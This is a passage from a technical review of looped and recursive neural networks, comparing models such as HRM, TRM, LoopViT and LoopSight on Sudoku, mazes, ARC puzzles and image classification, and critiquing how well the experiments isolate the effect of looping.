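In the second stage, the core has only its own state as input. Deng and colleagues intend this to make the core resolve dependencies between parts of the answer, such as two Sudoku cells that constrain each other. The core no longer needs a fresh copy of the puzzle if the first stage has stored all of it in the state. Deng and colleagues report an improvement of more than 10% over the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku and mazes, with up to eight times fewer parameters. Since that model also loops, the result is evidence for one way of looping over another, but it doesn't show how much a maze solver gains from looping itself.

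### ARC puzzles as images

Vision ARC (VARC) is an unlooped model that treats an ARC puzzle as a picture to transform into another picture. Its vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and processes each one as a token. Shu and colleagues' LoopViT replaces VARC's stack of distinct layers with a core whose layers are reused on each loop. In each layer of the core, attention connects distant parts of the grid and a small convolution combines neighbouring patches.

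LoopViT passes its hidden state, rather than a decoded grid, from one loop to the next, and receives the puzzle only at the start. Before it answers, it is trained further on the puzzle's example pairs and on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of them, which is how the core learns that puzzle's rule.

*LoopSight* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of this design but changes how the model reads out its answer. The paper's comparison gives scores as the percentage of puzzles solved and computation per inference in billions of FLOPs.

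| Model | Parameters | Loops | Billion FLOPs | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VARC | 18M | none | 56 | 54.5 | 8.3 |
| VARC ensemble | 73M | none | 230 | 60.4 | 11.1 |
| LoopViT-Small, rerun | 3.8M | 12 | 156 | 60.8 | 10.0 |
| LoopViT-Medium | 11M | 4–8 | 132–261 | 63.8 | 11.5 |
| LoopViT-Large | 18M | 4–8 | 218–433 | 65.8 | 14.2 |
| LoopSight-Small | 4.3M | 12 | 158 | 67.4 | 13.2 |
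| LoopSight-Large | 19M | 6 | 329 | 69.6 | 16.0 |

LoopViT beats VARC by 11.3 points on ARC-AGI-1 when both have 18 million parameters, but it uses roughly four to eight times as much computation. Comparing LoopViT-Medium with the VARC ensemble is fairer because they use about the same amount of computation. LoopViT-Medium leads by 3.4 points on ARC-AGI-1, despite being much smaller, and by only 0.4 points on ARC-AGI-2.

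Even that comparison doesn't isolate looping. VARC is a plain vision transformer without LoopViT's convolutions, and Shu and colleagues found that a core with convolutions beat a plain one at every core depth they tested. An ensemble also runs separate models instead of a longer chain of steps. The missing control is a stack of distinct layers with the looped core's design and effective depth. As Le and colleagues point out for language models, a gain at a fixed number of parameters may not hold at fixed depth.

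Comparisons within LoopViT give better evidence that the loops have an effect. When Shu and colleagues increased the number of loops from one to six, accuracy rose steeply with a two-layer core and by less with deeper cores.

The gain from LoopSight's readout is easier to interpret, because LoopSight-Small and the rerun LoopViT-Small use the same number of loops and almost the same computation. Wang and colleagues noticed that LoopViT sometimes reached the right grid and then changed it. LoopSight therefore keeps a separate memory of its draft and updates it on each loop:

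```
memory_n = a_n * candidate_n + (1 - a_n) * memory_{n-1}
```

The candidate is computed from the core's current state, and `a_n` controls how much of it the model writes to memory. At the start of training, `a_n` equals 1/`n`, so the memory is the average of all the candidates so far. Training then adjusts `a_n` for each patch and feature. On loop 12, it can range from about 0.6% to 59%, which lets the model leave one corner of the grid nearly unchanged while rewriting much of another.

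Decoding LoopViT's final state gives 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1. Averaging over the loops gives 61.8%, a single learned write value for the whole grid gives 64.4%, and LoopSight's finer control gives 67.4%. In a separate test on the training puzzles, LoopSight stayed near its best accuracy up to 24 loops, although training used at most 18. LoopSight's memory protects its draft from the loop, but the core never receives that memory, so LoopSight's success isn't evidence for feeding predictions back in as the pose network does.

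Wang and colleagues also tested both models on Sudokus with handwritten digits. After training only on easy puzzles, LoopViT completed 88.1% of new easy boards and 25.0% of harder ones, while LoopSight completed 89.6% and 27.7%. A neural cellular automaton, which updates each position from its neighbours, completed 87.8% of easy boards but needed 1,024 updates and about 6,500 times LoopViT's computation. Both approaches repeat a shared rule. Attention probably explains much of the difference in computation, since it can connect the two ends of a row in one step. The test did not include an unlooped network.

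### Looped world models

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. To look several actions ahead, it has to build each prediction on the last, so errors accumulate. *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop inside each prediction. The model's core runs several times to refine its prediction of the state that follows one action, and the refined prediction becomes the starting point for the next action. With five actions and eight loops each, the core would run 40 times.

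To keep the numbers in the state from growing out of control, the update shrinks the old state by multiplying it by learned factors between 0 and 1, then adds the input and the transformer's output. This makes runaway growth less likely, but it can still happen because the factors don't limit what the transformer adds.

Lu and colleagues' main tests use text, although the design also allows for images. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, their model of about one billion parameters was given five actions in a row and predicted the game's response exactly 68.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On ALFWorld, which involves household tasks, it ranked second of four models on exact matches.

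These results show that a small specialised model can compete with large general ones at predicting a game. They provide very little evidence about looping, because the models also differ in size, training and purpose. Testing the effect of looping would require comparing the model with an unlooped world model trained on the same data with the same computation, and measuring accuracy at several loop counts. For prediction from images, the case for looped world models still rests mostly on reasoning about their design.

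### When one look is nearly enough

Looping has less room to help with naming the main object in a photograph, because a single pass already does this well. Alabdulmohsin and Zhai (2025) tested looping on this task in *Recursive Inference Scaling*, which compares dozens of ways to repeat layers. Their preferred method, RINS, divides a network into two equal halves and runs the first half two or more times before the second.

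They applied it to SigLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Without special training, SigLIP can classify a photograph by choosing the label that matches it best. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and ends with a test by Wang and colleagues on ImageNet-100, which has only 100 of ImageNet's categories.

| Model and test | Held equal | Unlooped | Looped |
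| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP, first half run twice | Training computation | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| SigLIP, first half run three times | Training examples | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| Image-only transformer, 1,000 epochs | Inference cost, by giving the unlooped model sharper images | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| LoopViT against a plain transformer, ImageNet-100 | Inference computation | 58.6 | 67.5 |

The larger SigLIP gain, which reached 2.3 points when training skipped some repetitions at random, comes from a comparison in which the looped model ran up to twice as many layers per example. With equal training computation, the gain was 0.7 points, and the looped model still needed about 50% more computation to run. Results on other tests were mixed. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, but fell slightly for finding the right caption for an image on COCO, a collection of captioned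 photographs.

Extra inference computation helped the image-only transformer most when it was used to process higher-resolution images. In a shorter training run, looped models scored 75.2%, compared with 74.9% for an unlooped model using images of the same size. Higher-resolution images raised the unlooped model's score to 75.7%. Alabdulmohsin and Zhai conclude that looping helps with language because language has similar patterns at the scale of words, sentences and longer texts, and that images lack this property.

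The ARC and pose results are hard to explain by language alone, since those tasks involve no text. The form of the answer may better predict whether feeding predictions back helps, because a pose or a grid can record partial progress, unlike a single label or the yes-or-no answer in the toy example.

 

The ImageNet-100 result seems to contradict this, because the looped model LoopViT beat a plain transformer by 8.9 points with almost equal computation. But LoopViT also has fewer parameters (3.5 million versus 22 million) and uses convolutions, which the plain transformer's layers lack. Both models were trained from scratch for 100 epochs on a reduced set of categories. In that setting, a smaller network with a built-in preference for local patterns could well have an advantage even without looping. Testing an unlooped version of LoopViT's layers, run to the same depth, would show how much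 of the gain comes from looping.

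## How small recursive models solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles

Two models from 2025 showed that very small networks can solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles by improving a draft grid step by step. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau made by simplifying HRM, has seven million, or five million in its Sudoku version. For each puzzle set, the researchers trained a separate copy from random starting values, using only problems and finished answers, with no text or written-out reasoning.

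### HRM's fast and slow modules

HRM has an input layer, two four-layer transformers and an output layer. The fast transformer `f_L` updates a state `z_L`, and the slow transformer `f_H` updates a state `z_H`:

```
z_L = f_L(z_L + z_H + x)      fast update
z_H = f_H(z_H + z_L)          slow update
```

The plus signs mean that the model adds the vectors for each cell together before the first layer. In the benchmark runs, the six network calls go in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow, for a total of 24 layer executions. The output layer then turns `z_H` into a grid.

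Wang and colleagues chose two speeds because simple loops tend to settle near a fixed point too early, so the remaining loops do little. In HRM, the fast state can start to settle while the slow state, `z_H`, stays the same. The slow update then changes `z_H`, and this new input makes the fast state change again. In their measurements, the fast state's changes shrank within each cycle and jumped after each slow update. But according to Jolicoeur-Martineau, those measurements used seven cycles of seven fast steps. The benchmark runs use two cycles of two fast steps, which leaves the states little time to settle.

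Wang and colleagues also compared the trained HRM with the mouse cortex. They used a standard measure of how many independent directions a state varies in, and got about 90 for `z_H` and 30 for `z_L`. This ratio of three is not far from the 2.25 between higher and lower cortical areas in mice, and an untrained HRM showed no such difference. They describe this evidence as correlational, and it doesn't show that having two modules makes the model more accurate.

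### Training without storing every step

Training a network requires the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute it, works backwards through every layer that ran, so the computer has to store intermediate results from all of them. For a looped model, the memory needed grows with the number of loops.

HRM saves memory with an approximation from research on deep equilibrium models, which loop until they reach a fixed point. Suppose the state has settled at `z*`, so that `z* = f(z*, θ)`, where `θ` stands for the parameters. The effect of the parameters on the settled state is then:

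```
dz*/dθ = (I - J)^(-1) · ∂f/∂θ
       = (I + J + J² + J³ + ...) · ∂f/∂θ
```

Here `∂f/∂θ` is the direct effect of the parameters on one loop. `J` measures how a small change in the state before a loop affects the state after it, and `I` is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In the series, `I` accounts for the parameters' effect through the last loop, `J` for their effect through the loop before it, and so on. HRM keeps only `I`. In practice, it backpropagates through the last fast call and the last slow call and treats everything earlier as fixed, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of calls.

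For example, if the state `z` is a single number and each loop computes `0.5z + θ`, the state settles at `2θ`, so the true gradient is 2. The approximation gives 1, which has the right sign but is half the size. If each loop computes `0.9z + θ` instead, the state settles at `10θ` and the approximation is a tenth of the true gradient. In a real network, where many numbers affect each other, the approximate gradient can also point in the wrong direction.

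The formula holds only at a fixed point, and Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM probably doesn't reach one. HRM makes only four network calls before the two used to compute the gradient. Even in the longer demonstration, the slow state was still changing at every step.

### Deep supervision and the stop signal

Six calls are too few for many hard puzzles, so HRM starts again from the states it ended with, up to 16 times. Each of these rounds is a supervision step, and in training it has four parts:

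1. The model makes its six calls, starting from the states that the previous step left.
2. It decodes a draft, and the training program compares that draft with the correct grid.
3. The program updates the parameters immediately.
4. Both states go on to the next step as plain numbers, with no gradient connecting the two steps.

This is called deep supervision. HRM can execute 16 × 24 = 384 layers on one puzzle, but backpropagation never covers more than the eight layers in the last two calls. Training on every draft also teaches the network to improve states from both early and late in a run, which ALBERT's training on the final output alone did not. The drawback is that no step is trained to produce a state that becomes useful only later, because the later error isn't propagated back to it. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* attributes much more of HRM's ARC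 score to this outer loop than to the two modules.

Spending 16 steps on every training puzzle would be slow, so HRM learns when to stop. A small output layer uses `z_H` to predict one value for halting and another for continuing. The target for halting is 1 if the current grid is completely right and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is normally the larger of the two values the model predicts after one more step. This is a form of Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method for estimating how well each available action will turn out.

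Training moves on to a new puzzle when the halting value is higher than the continuing value. The program randomly requires a longer minimum run on some puzzles, so that the model also practises on later drafts. On Sudoku-Extreme, HRM averaged fewer than two steps per training puzzle. In testing, it always runs all 16 steps, so the stop signal affects only how training time is divided between puzzles.

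Wang and colleagues also decoded the model's intermediate drafts. On mazes, early drafts contained several possible paths at once, and later ones dropped the blocked or inefficient paths and refined what was left. On Sudoku, the model filled in digits and then took some of them back, much like a search that backtracks from dead ends. ARC drafts changed gradually, with less backtracking. Wang and colleagues describe these drafts but leave open what algorithm the network runs. Allowing more steps in testing than in training improved accuracy on Sudoku but hardly helped on ARC. They explain the difference by saying that ARC solutions need only a few transformations.

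### TRM's loop

TRM keeps deep supervision and simplifies most of the rest. Its draft `y` corresponds to HRM's slow state and its working state `z` to the fast one, but a single two-layer network updates both. With the paper's settings, the loop looks like this:

```
y, z = fixed starting vectors
repeat up to 16 times:              supervision steps
    repeat 3 times:                 cycles (T = 3)
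        repeat 6 times:             updates of z (n = 6)
            z = net(x + y + z)
        y = net(y + z)
    answer = output_layer(y)
    q = stop_layer(y)
    in training:
        update the parameters from the errors in answer and q,
            backpropagating through the third cycle only
        if q > 0, move on to a new puzzle
    carry y and z forward as plain numbers
```

Each cycle calls the two-layer network seven times, six for `z` and one for `y`. Three cycles therefore execute 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers per supervision step, and 16 steps bring the effective depth to 672. HRM has an effective depth of 384 and almost four times as many parameters.

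Those are the settings for Sudoku. For ARC, the released code updates `z` four times per cycle instead of six, as McGovern (2025) notes in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) therefore counts 30 layers per step for TRM on ARC and 480 in total.

The same network can do both jobs because its input shows which one to do. It updates the working state `z` when the sum includes the problem `x`, and the draft `y` when `x` is missing. When Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded both states for one solved Sudoku, `y` gave the correct grid, while `z` gave a jumble of repeated digits and blanks.

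TRM also drops the fixed-point approximation, so its state doesn't need to have settled before backpropagation. It runs the first two cycles without gradients, then backpropagates through all seven calls in the third. Because deep supervision already trains the network to improve whatever draft it receives, the first two cycles should give the third a better starting point.

TRM's stop signal is also simpler than HRM's. TRM predicts only whether the current grid is completely right, and training moves on when the prediction is yes. HRM's target for continuing depends on the next step, so each parameter update takes two runs of the model instead of TRM's one. Glass and colleagues describe how this works with batches, the groups of puzzles that a computer trains on together. Each puzzle occupies a slot, every parameter update runs one supervision step on all the slots, and a new puzzle replaces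 each finished one. A batch therefore mixes new puzzles with puzzles whose drafts have already been through several steps.

### One Sudoku cell through three rounds

This illustration uses a real puzzle from Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper, but the drafts are made up. The bottom row begins with five blanks:

```
6 _ _ _ 2 _ _ 5 7
```

The clues elsewhere in the grid leave 1, 3 or 8 for the second cell, 1 or 8 for the fourth, 1 or 3 for the sixth, and 3 or 9 for the seventh. The seventh cell should be 9, but the model starts with 3. A round here is one supervision step.

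| Round | Draft of the bottom row | Seventh cell | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 1 4 8 2 3 3 5 7 | 3 | two 3s |
| 2 | 6 1 4 8 2 1 3 5 7 | 3 | two 1s |
| 3 | 6 1 4 8 2 3 9 5 7 | 9 | none |

In the first round, the model gives the seventh cell a 55% probability of being 3 and a 45% probability of being 9. The rounded draft therefore has a 3 in both the sixth and seventh cells. In the second round, the updates of `z` combine this draft with the clues. One way to remove the conflict is to change the sixth cell to 1, its only other option. The update of `y` does that, but it creates a new conflict because the second cell is already a 1.

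In the third round, the updates of `z` work out more consequences. If the seventh cell is 3, the sixth has to be 1, the fourth then has to be 8, and no digit is left for the second, so the 3 must be wrong. The update of `y` changes the seventh cell to 9 and the sixth back to 3, and the row is correct.

The model can do this because no digit in the draft is final. A language model that writes its answer from left to right can't go back and change the seventh digit after writing the eighth. In the example, `y` holds the current digits, and `z` records that changing the sixth cell didn't help. A trained network updates all 81 cells at once and might not make any deductions like these.

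### A thousand puzzles, a million grids

Both models became known for learning from about 1,000 examples, but that number excludes augmented examples, which are altered copies of the training puzzles. In Sudoku, swapping all the 3s and 7s gives another valid puzzle, and so does swapping the top three rows with the middle three. With 1,000 shuffled copies of each training puzzle, the model trains on about a million grids. The copies also encode knowledge about Sudoku that the model would otherwise have to learn, such as the fact that the digits are interchangeable.

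For mazes, HRM used no augmentation, while TRM's paper lists eight versions of each maze, made by rotating and flipping it. Glass and colleagues found a mistake in this step. A rotated path often breaks the tie-breaking rule used for the stored answers, so the training answers contradict the test answers. In their tests, TRM scored 84.6% without augmentation and 11.7% with the faulty copies. The published score is 85.3%, so it may well come from a run without the copies. After they recomputed the path for each altered maze, TRM averaged 94.5% over two runs, counting each run's best score during training. One of the two runs then fell to 72.1% by the end of training.

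On ARC-AGI-1, the training data covers 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, the 400 public evaluation tasks and 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC. For ARC-AGI-2, McGovern lists 1,000 training tasks, 120 evaluation tasks and the same 160 ConceptARC tasks. Each task gets 1,000 copies with rotated, flipped or shifted grids and different colours.

The models train on the solved example pairs that come with each evaluation task, but the answers to the test grids stay hidden. This training is essential because HRM and TRM receive only the test grid and a learned vector that identifies the task and the altered copy. They never get the example pairs as input, so they have to learn the rule during training and connect it with that vector. ARC Prize points out that HRM can't attempt a task whose identifier was not in its training data.

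*What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) reports 50,911 of these vectors in its ARC-AGI-1 version of TRM. At 512 numbers each, they add about 26 million numbers to the seven million parameters usually counted.

McGovern tested how much of a task's rule the vectors can hold. He gave new tasks to a TRM trained on ARC-AGI-1 and trained only their identifying vectors, keeping the network fixed. It solved almost none of them. Training the whole network worked better, and a model that he pretrained and then trained briefly on the hidden tasks of the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 6.67%. The model apparently has to store at least some of what it learns about a new task in the shared network.

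### Voting across copies

When HRM solves an ARC test grid, it also solves 1,000 altered copies of that grid. One copy might be rotated by 90 degrees, with red and blue swapped. The program reverses these changes in the model's answer so that it can be compared with the answers from the other copies. The two most common answers become the model's two attempts. TRM uses the same kind of vote.

If 410 copies lead to grid A, 350 to grid B and the rest to various other grids, the model submits A and B, and it gets the point if either is completely right. Both attempts come from the same vote, so the model chooses B before it could learn whether A is right. ARC Prize allows two attempts because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, according to its launch post, quoted in *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*. People also get two attempts, and Chollet and colleagues report that for each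 ARC-AGI-2 evaluation task, at least two of the people tested solved it within that limit.

On Sudoku and mazes, HRM and TRM give a single answer without a vote.

### The original scores

The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers, with two attempts allowed on the ARC sets. "Direct prediction" refers to an eight-layer transformer that Wang and colleagues made the same size as HRM and trained in the same setup.

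| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prediction | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM with mixing layer | 5M on Sudoku, 19M elsewhere | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The 45% and 8% ARC scores in the abstract of TRM's paper are rounded results from the attention version. No version of TRM has the best score on all four sets.

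HRM far outperforms direct prediction on Sudoku and mazes. Even when trained on all 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles instead of 1,000, direct prediction reached only 16.9% accuracy, while HRM solved nearly every puzzle. Wang and colleagues found that a wider unlooped transformer did no better, and a deeper one improved but remained far behind HRM. However, the comparison between direct prediction and HRM matches their parameter counts, not their depth or computation. An eight-layer network that runs once performs about 1/48 as many layer executions as HRM does in its 16 steps.

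On ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved about six of the 120 public evaluation tasks and TRM about nine. McGovern's rerun of TRM scored 10%, a difference he attributes to chance in training. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), which Jolicoeur-Martineau co-wrote, reports 9.7% for another rerun. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM's lead is about 17 tasks out of 400. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRM won the competition's first prize for papers.

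Later models have beaten most of these scores. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* reaches 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme by adding random noise to 100 parallel runs of a trained TRM and choosing the answer with the highest stop-signal score. Glass and colleagues' single-state model scores 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.3% and 9.5% on the same benchmarks for a model that learns to make random changes to its state. Both are clear improvements on ARC-AGI-1, but neither beats the reruns of TRM on ARC-AGI-2.

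### What TRM's parts contribute

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of TRM at a time and trained it again on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Version | Accuracy | Layers per step | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRM | 87.4 | 42 | 5M |
| HRM's stop signal | 86.1 | 42 | 5M |
| Separate networks for `y` and `z` | 82.4 | 42 | 10M |
| No averaging of parameters | 79.9 | 42 | 5M |
| Four layers, three updates of `z` | 79.5 | 48 | 10M |
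| Attention instead of the mixing layer | 74.7 | 42 | 7M |
| Two cycles, two updates of `z` | 73.7 | 12 | 5M |
| HRM's approximate gradient | 56.5 | 42 | 5M |

The way the gradient is computed affects TRM's accuracy most. With HRM's approximation, accuracy drops to 56.5%, close to HRM's 55.0%. Backpropagating through only the last four of the seven calls was no better than using all seven. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried replacing the recursion with a method that searches for a fixed point, which would have made the approximation easier to justify. Training became slower and accuracy on new puzzles fell, so reaching a fixed point doesn't seem to explain why these models work.

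The result for layers is more surprising, since larger networks usually do better. Doubling the layers and halving the updates of `z` kept the effective depth about the same but lowered accuracy by eight points. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting, in which a larger network trained on so little data learns the training puzzles without learning to solve new ones. Replacing part of the network with a mixture of experts, which adds parameters but uses only some of them at a time, also made accuracy much worse.

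More looping improves TRM's accuracy only up to a point. Accuracy rises from 63.2% with one cycle of two updates to 81.9% with two cycles of four and 87.4% with three cycles of six, then falls to 84.2% with four cycles of eight. HRM improves much less with longer schedules. Its best result in the same comparison is 62.3%, at 84 layers per step, so its shorter schedule doesn't explain why it trails TRM.

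The mixing layer is a simpler replacement for self-attention. Attention uses the current contents of the cells to calculate how much information to pass between them, while a mixing layer learns fixed weights between positions. Fixed weights suit Sudoku, where the same cells always constrain each other. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) found almost the same gap on Sudoku, with 87.4% for mixing and 72.2% for attention. In a maze, the connections between cells change from one puzzle to the next, and the mixing version solved none. Grid size is another likely reason for that failure, since the table of weights grows from 6,561 entries for 81 cells to 810,000 for a 30×30 grid.

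Changing the number of states from two also lowered TRM's accuracy, to 71.9% with one state and 77.6% with seven, one for each call in a cycle. But Glass and colleagues have since reached 91.2% with their single state of fast and slow numbers. They suggest that `y` helped TRM mainly by limiting overfitting, because everything had to pass through a slowly changing draft before it could affect the answer.

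The smaller differences in the table may be chance. Baek and colleagues trained the unmodified TRM three times and got an average of 83.6%, only about a point more than the version with separate networks. One network is clearly enough, but it may not be better than two. Results also depend on when training stops. Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice with a slightly different recipe, and both runs peaked at about 88% before ending at 70.0% and 84.6%. TRM is tested with a running average of its parameters over many updates instead of the latest values, which is meant to limit such drops. The losses from the approximate gradient, the shorter loop and the single state are probably too large to come from this kind of variation.

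Jolicoeur-Martineau says nobody has yet explained why recursion helps so much more than a larger and deeper network. She suspects overfitting but has no theory to support this. Her results are consistent with overfitting, since every change that added parameters to the Sudoku model lowered its accuracy. But she doesn't report results for an unlooped network with 42 distinct layers, trained on the same puzzles with the same deep supervision.

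## Where the puzzle models' accuracy comes from

Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments changed the loop but not the altered copies of each puzzle, the identifying vectors or the vote. Other researchers have since tested those too. When ARC Prize ran HRM on hidden tasks in 2025, the model solved 32% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with about 41% of the public ones, and 2% of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize considered the nine-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 rather large, but nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and an overfitted model might have scored 10% or less. The ARC-AGI-1 result therefore holds up reasonably well, though it is harder to explain.

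### One module or two

To test the fast and slow modules, the foundation replaced both with an ordinary transformer of the same size, 27 million parameters, and left the rest of HRM's training and testing unchanged. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM on ARC-AGI-1 without any tuning. The two were level with a single supervision step. HRM did somewhat better with more steps, but it also does more computation in each step, which may explain part of its lead.

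The result is similar on Sudoku. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer that updates a single state 16 times. It solved 51.4% of 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, slightly more than the HRM that Wang and colleagues released. An eight-layer transformer run once never solved more than 0.4%. The 51.4% slightly overstates the looped network's accuracy, because it is the best result from four training checkpoints compared on the test puzzles. Two epochs later, the same network solved only 25.4%.

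*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared one shared module with two separate ones at equal parameter counts. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, and they tied on arithmetic. Since TRM also merged the two modules and outscored HRM, the hierarchy is almost certainly not the source of the models' accuracy.

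### Steps in training and steps at test time

The outer loop matters far more. When ARC Prize raised the maximum number of supervision steps in training from one to two, HRM's ARC-AGI-1 score rose by 13 points. With eight steps, the score was double the one-step score.

The foundation then trained HRM with up to 16 steps but stopped it after the first step at test time. This model still scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single step. Running more steps at test time added less. On ARC, then, most of the outer loop's benefit comes from using it during training, plausibly because the network learns from drafts of every quality.

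*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports a similar result for TRM, which reaches most of its final accuracy in the first supervision step. Even one supervision step repeats the shared layers several times, so neither result means that a single pass through those layers is enough.

Later steps help more on some puzzles than on others. Rodrigues and Kang decoded HRM's drafts on mazes and found a valid path in 24.7% of them after the first step and 88.7% after the second, but the share then levelled off near 93%. Accuracy on Sudoku keeps improving for much longer. In tests by Baek and colleagues, TRM solved 79.3% of Sudoku-Extreme after eight steps, 83.6% after 16, the number used in training, and 92.1% after 320.

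Rodrigues and Kang also interfered with HRM's states to find out whether later steps build on earlier ones. On Sudoku, HRM normally gets 81.8% of cells right. Freezing the slow state near the start of the run lowered that accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. Replacing the slow state partway through with one from another puzzle lowered accuracy by about 60 points, and the model overwrote some of the printed clues with digits that suited the other puzzle.

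On mazes, the roles of the two states were largely reversed. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state did little harm until the last step. HRM does carry a partial solution forward, but Jolicoeur-Martineau's interpretation of the slow state as the current solution fits Sudoku better than mazes.

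It is harder to tell what the network does with that solution. A simple classifier could tell from either state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a digit clashed with another in its row. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the direction the classifier relied on, HRM's accuracy fell no more than when they removed a random direction. HRM may therefore not use the information in that form, so the classifier's success isn't good evidence that the network checks the rules.

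### What the model learns from the test tasks

HRM normally trains on examples from 960 ARC tasks. When ARC Prize trained it on examples from just the 400 evaluation tasks, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM can therefore reach about three quarters of its usual score by training only on the solved examples from the tasks it is tested on.

The foundation compares this to program synthesis, describing training as writing a program for each task into the network's parameters. Liao and Gu's earlier "ARC-AGI without pretraining" is a more extreme version that trains on each task separately and solves 21%. HRM can still transfer something between evaluation tasks. The foundation did not have time to train HRM on one task at a time, but guessed that the result would be close to Liao and Gu's.

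The learned identifiers are essential to this scheme. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when the correct identifier was replaced with a blank or random one. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that supplying the example pairs as input had worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers worked much better on a dataset as small as ARC.

The altered copies help in both training and voting. ARC Prize found that 300 copies per task were nearly as good as HRM's 1,000, and that 30 came within 4% of the best result. Having many copies mattered more in training than in voting. For TRM, however, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports that the full vote raised first-answer accuracy by 10.75 points over a single prediction on the original grid. These findings are compatible if voting over a few copies already provides most of the benefit.

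A model can also reach this level on ARC without looping its layers. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the same kind of data and a learned vector for each puzzle. It matches TRM's 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2. This transformer still computes in serial steps, because it generates its grid one token at a time, as a language model does. Even so, a good part of the tiny models' ARC score seems to come from training on the test tasks' examples, whichever network is used.

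### What a single pass achieves

The failure of a non-recursive network is some evidence that recursion matters. The direct-prediction transformer from the HRM and TRM papers, which has 27 million parameters, scored 0% on both Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-2. Baek and colleagues cite this result and conclude that single-pass models cannot solve either at any size, but one network of one size is weak evidence for that claim.

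Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a single-pass control of their own, along with HRM, TRM, the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) from Gao and colleagues, and a new looped model with 13.6 million parameters. They added two tasks to the usual four:

- **Arithmetic.** The model sees three to eight numbers and a result, and has to recover the missing operators. With eight numbers, there are 16,384 combinations to choose from. One test uses results in the same range as in training, and another uses larger ones.
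- **Game of Life.** A grid of live and dead cells changes step by step, and each cell's next state depends only on the cell itself and its eight neighbours. The model receives a starting grid and a number of steps, and has to output the final grid.

The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers, with two attempts on ARC.

| Test | Single pass | HRM | TRM | URM | New looped model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
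| Arithmetic, familiar results | 78.5 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic, larger results | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Maze-Hard | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 11.7 |

The looped models far outperform the single-pass network on mazes and Sudoku, but on ARC-AGI-1 HRM leads it by only seven points. On the Game of Life, HRM and TRM do no better than the single-pass network. This is the most surprising result, because the task consists of applying one rule repeatedly, which should suit a loop.

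Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained on the full Sudoku training set, without altered copies, rather than on 1,000 puzzles, so the 98.4% isn't directly comparable with the scores of models that learned from 1,000. Training on the full set probably also explains why their single pass scores 18.3% instead of zero, since Wang and colleagues' direct prediction improved about as much with the full set. Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe the HRM and TRM scores as new runs, but three of them match the published figures to the decimal (TRM's 87.4% and 44.6%, and HRM's 40.3%), which would be unlikely if the models had been trained again.

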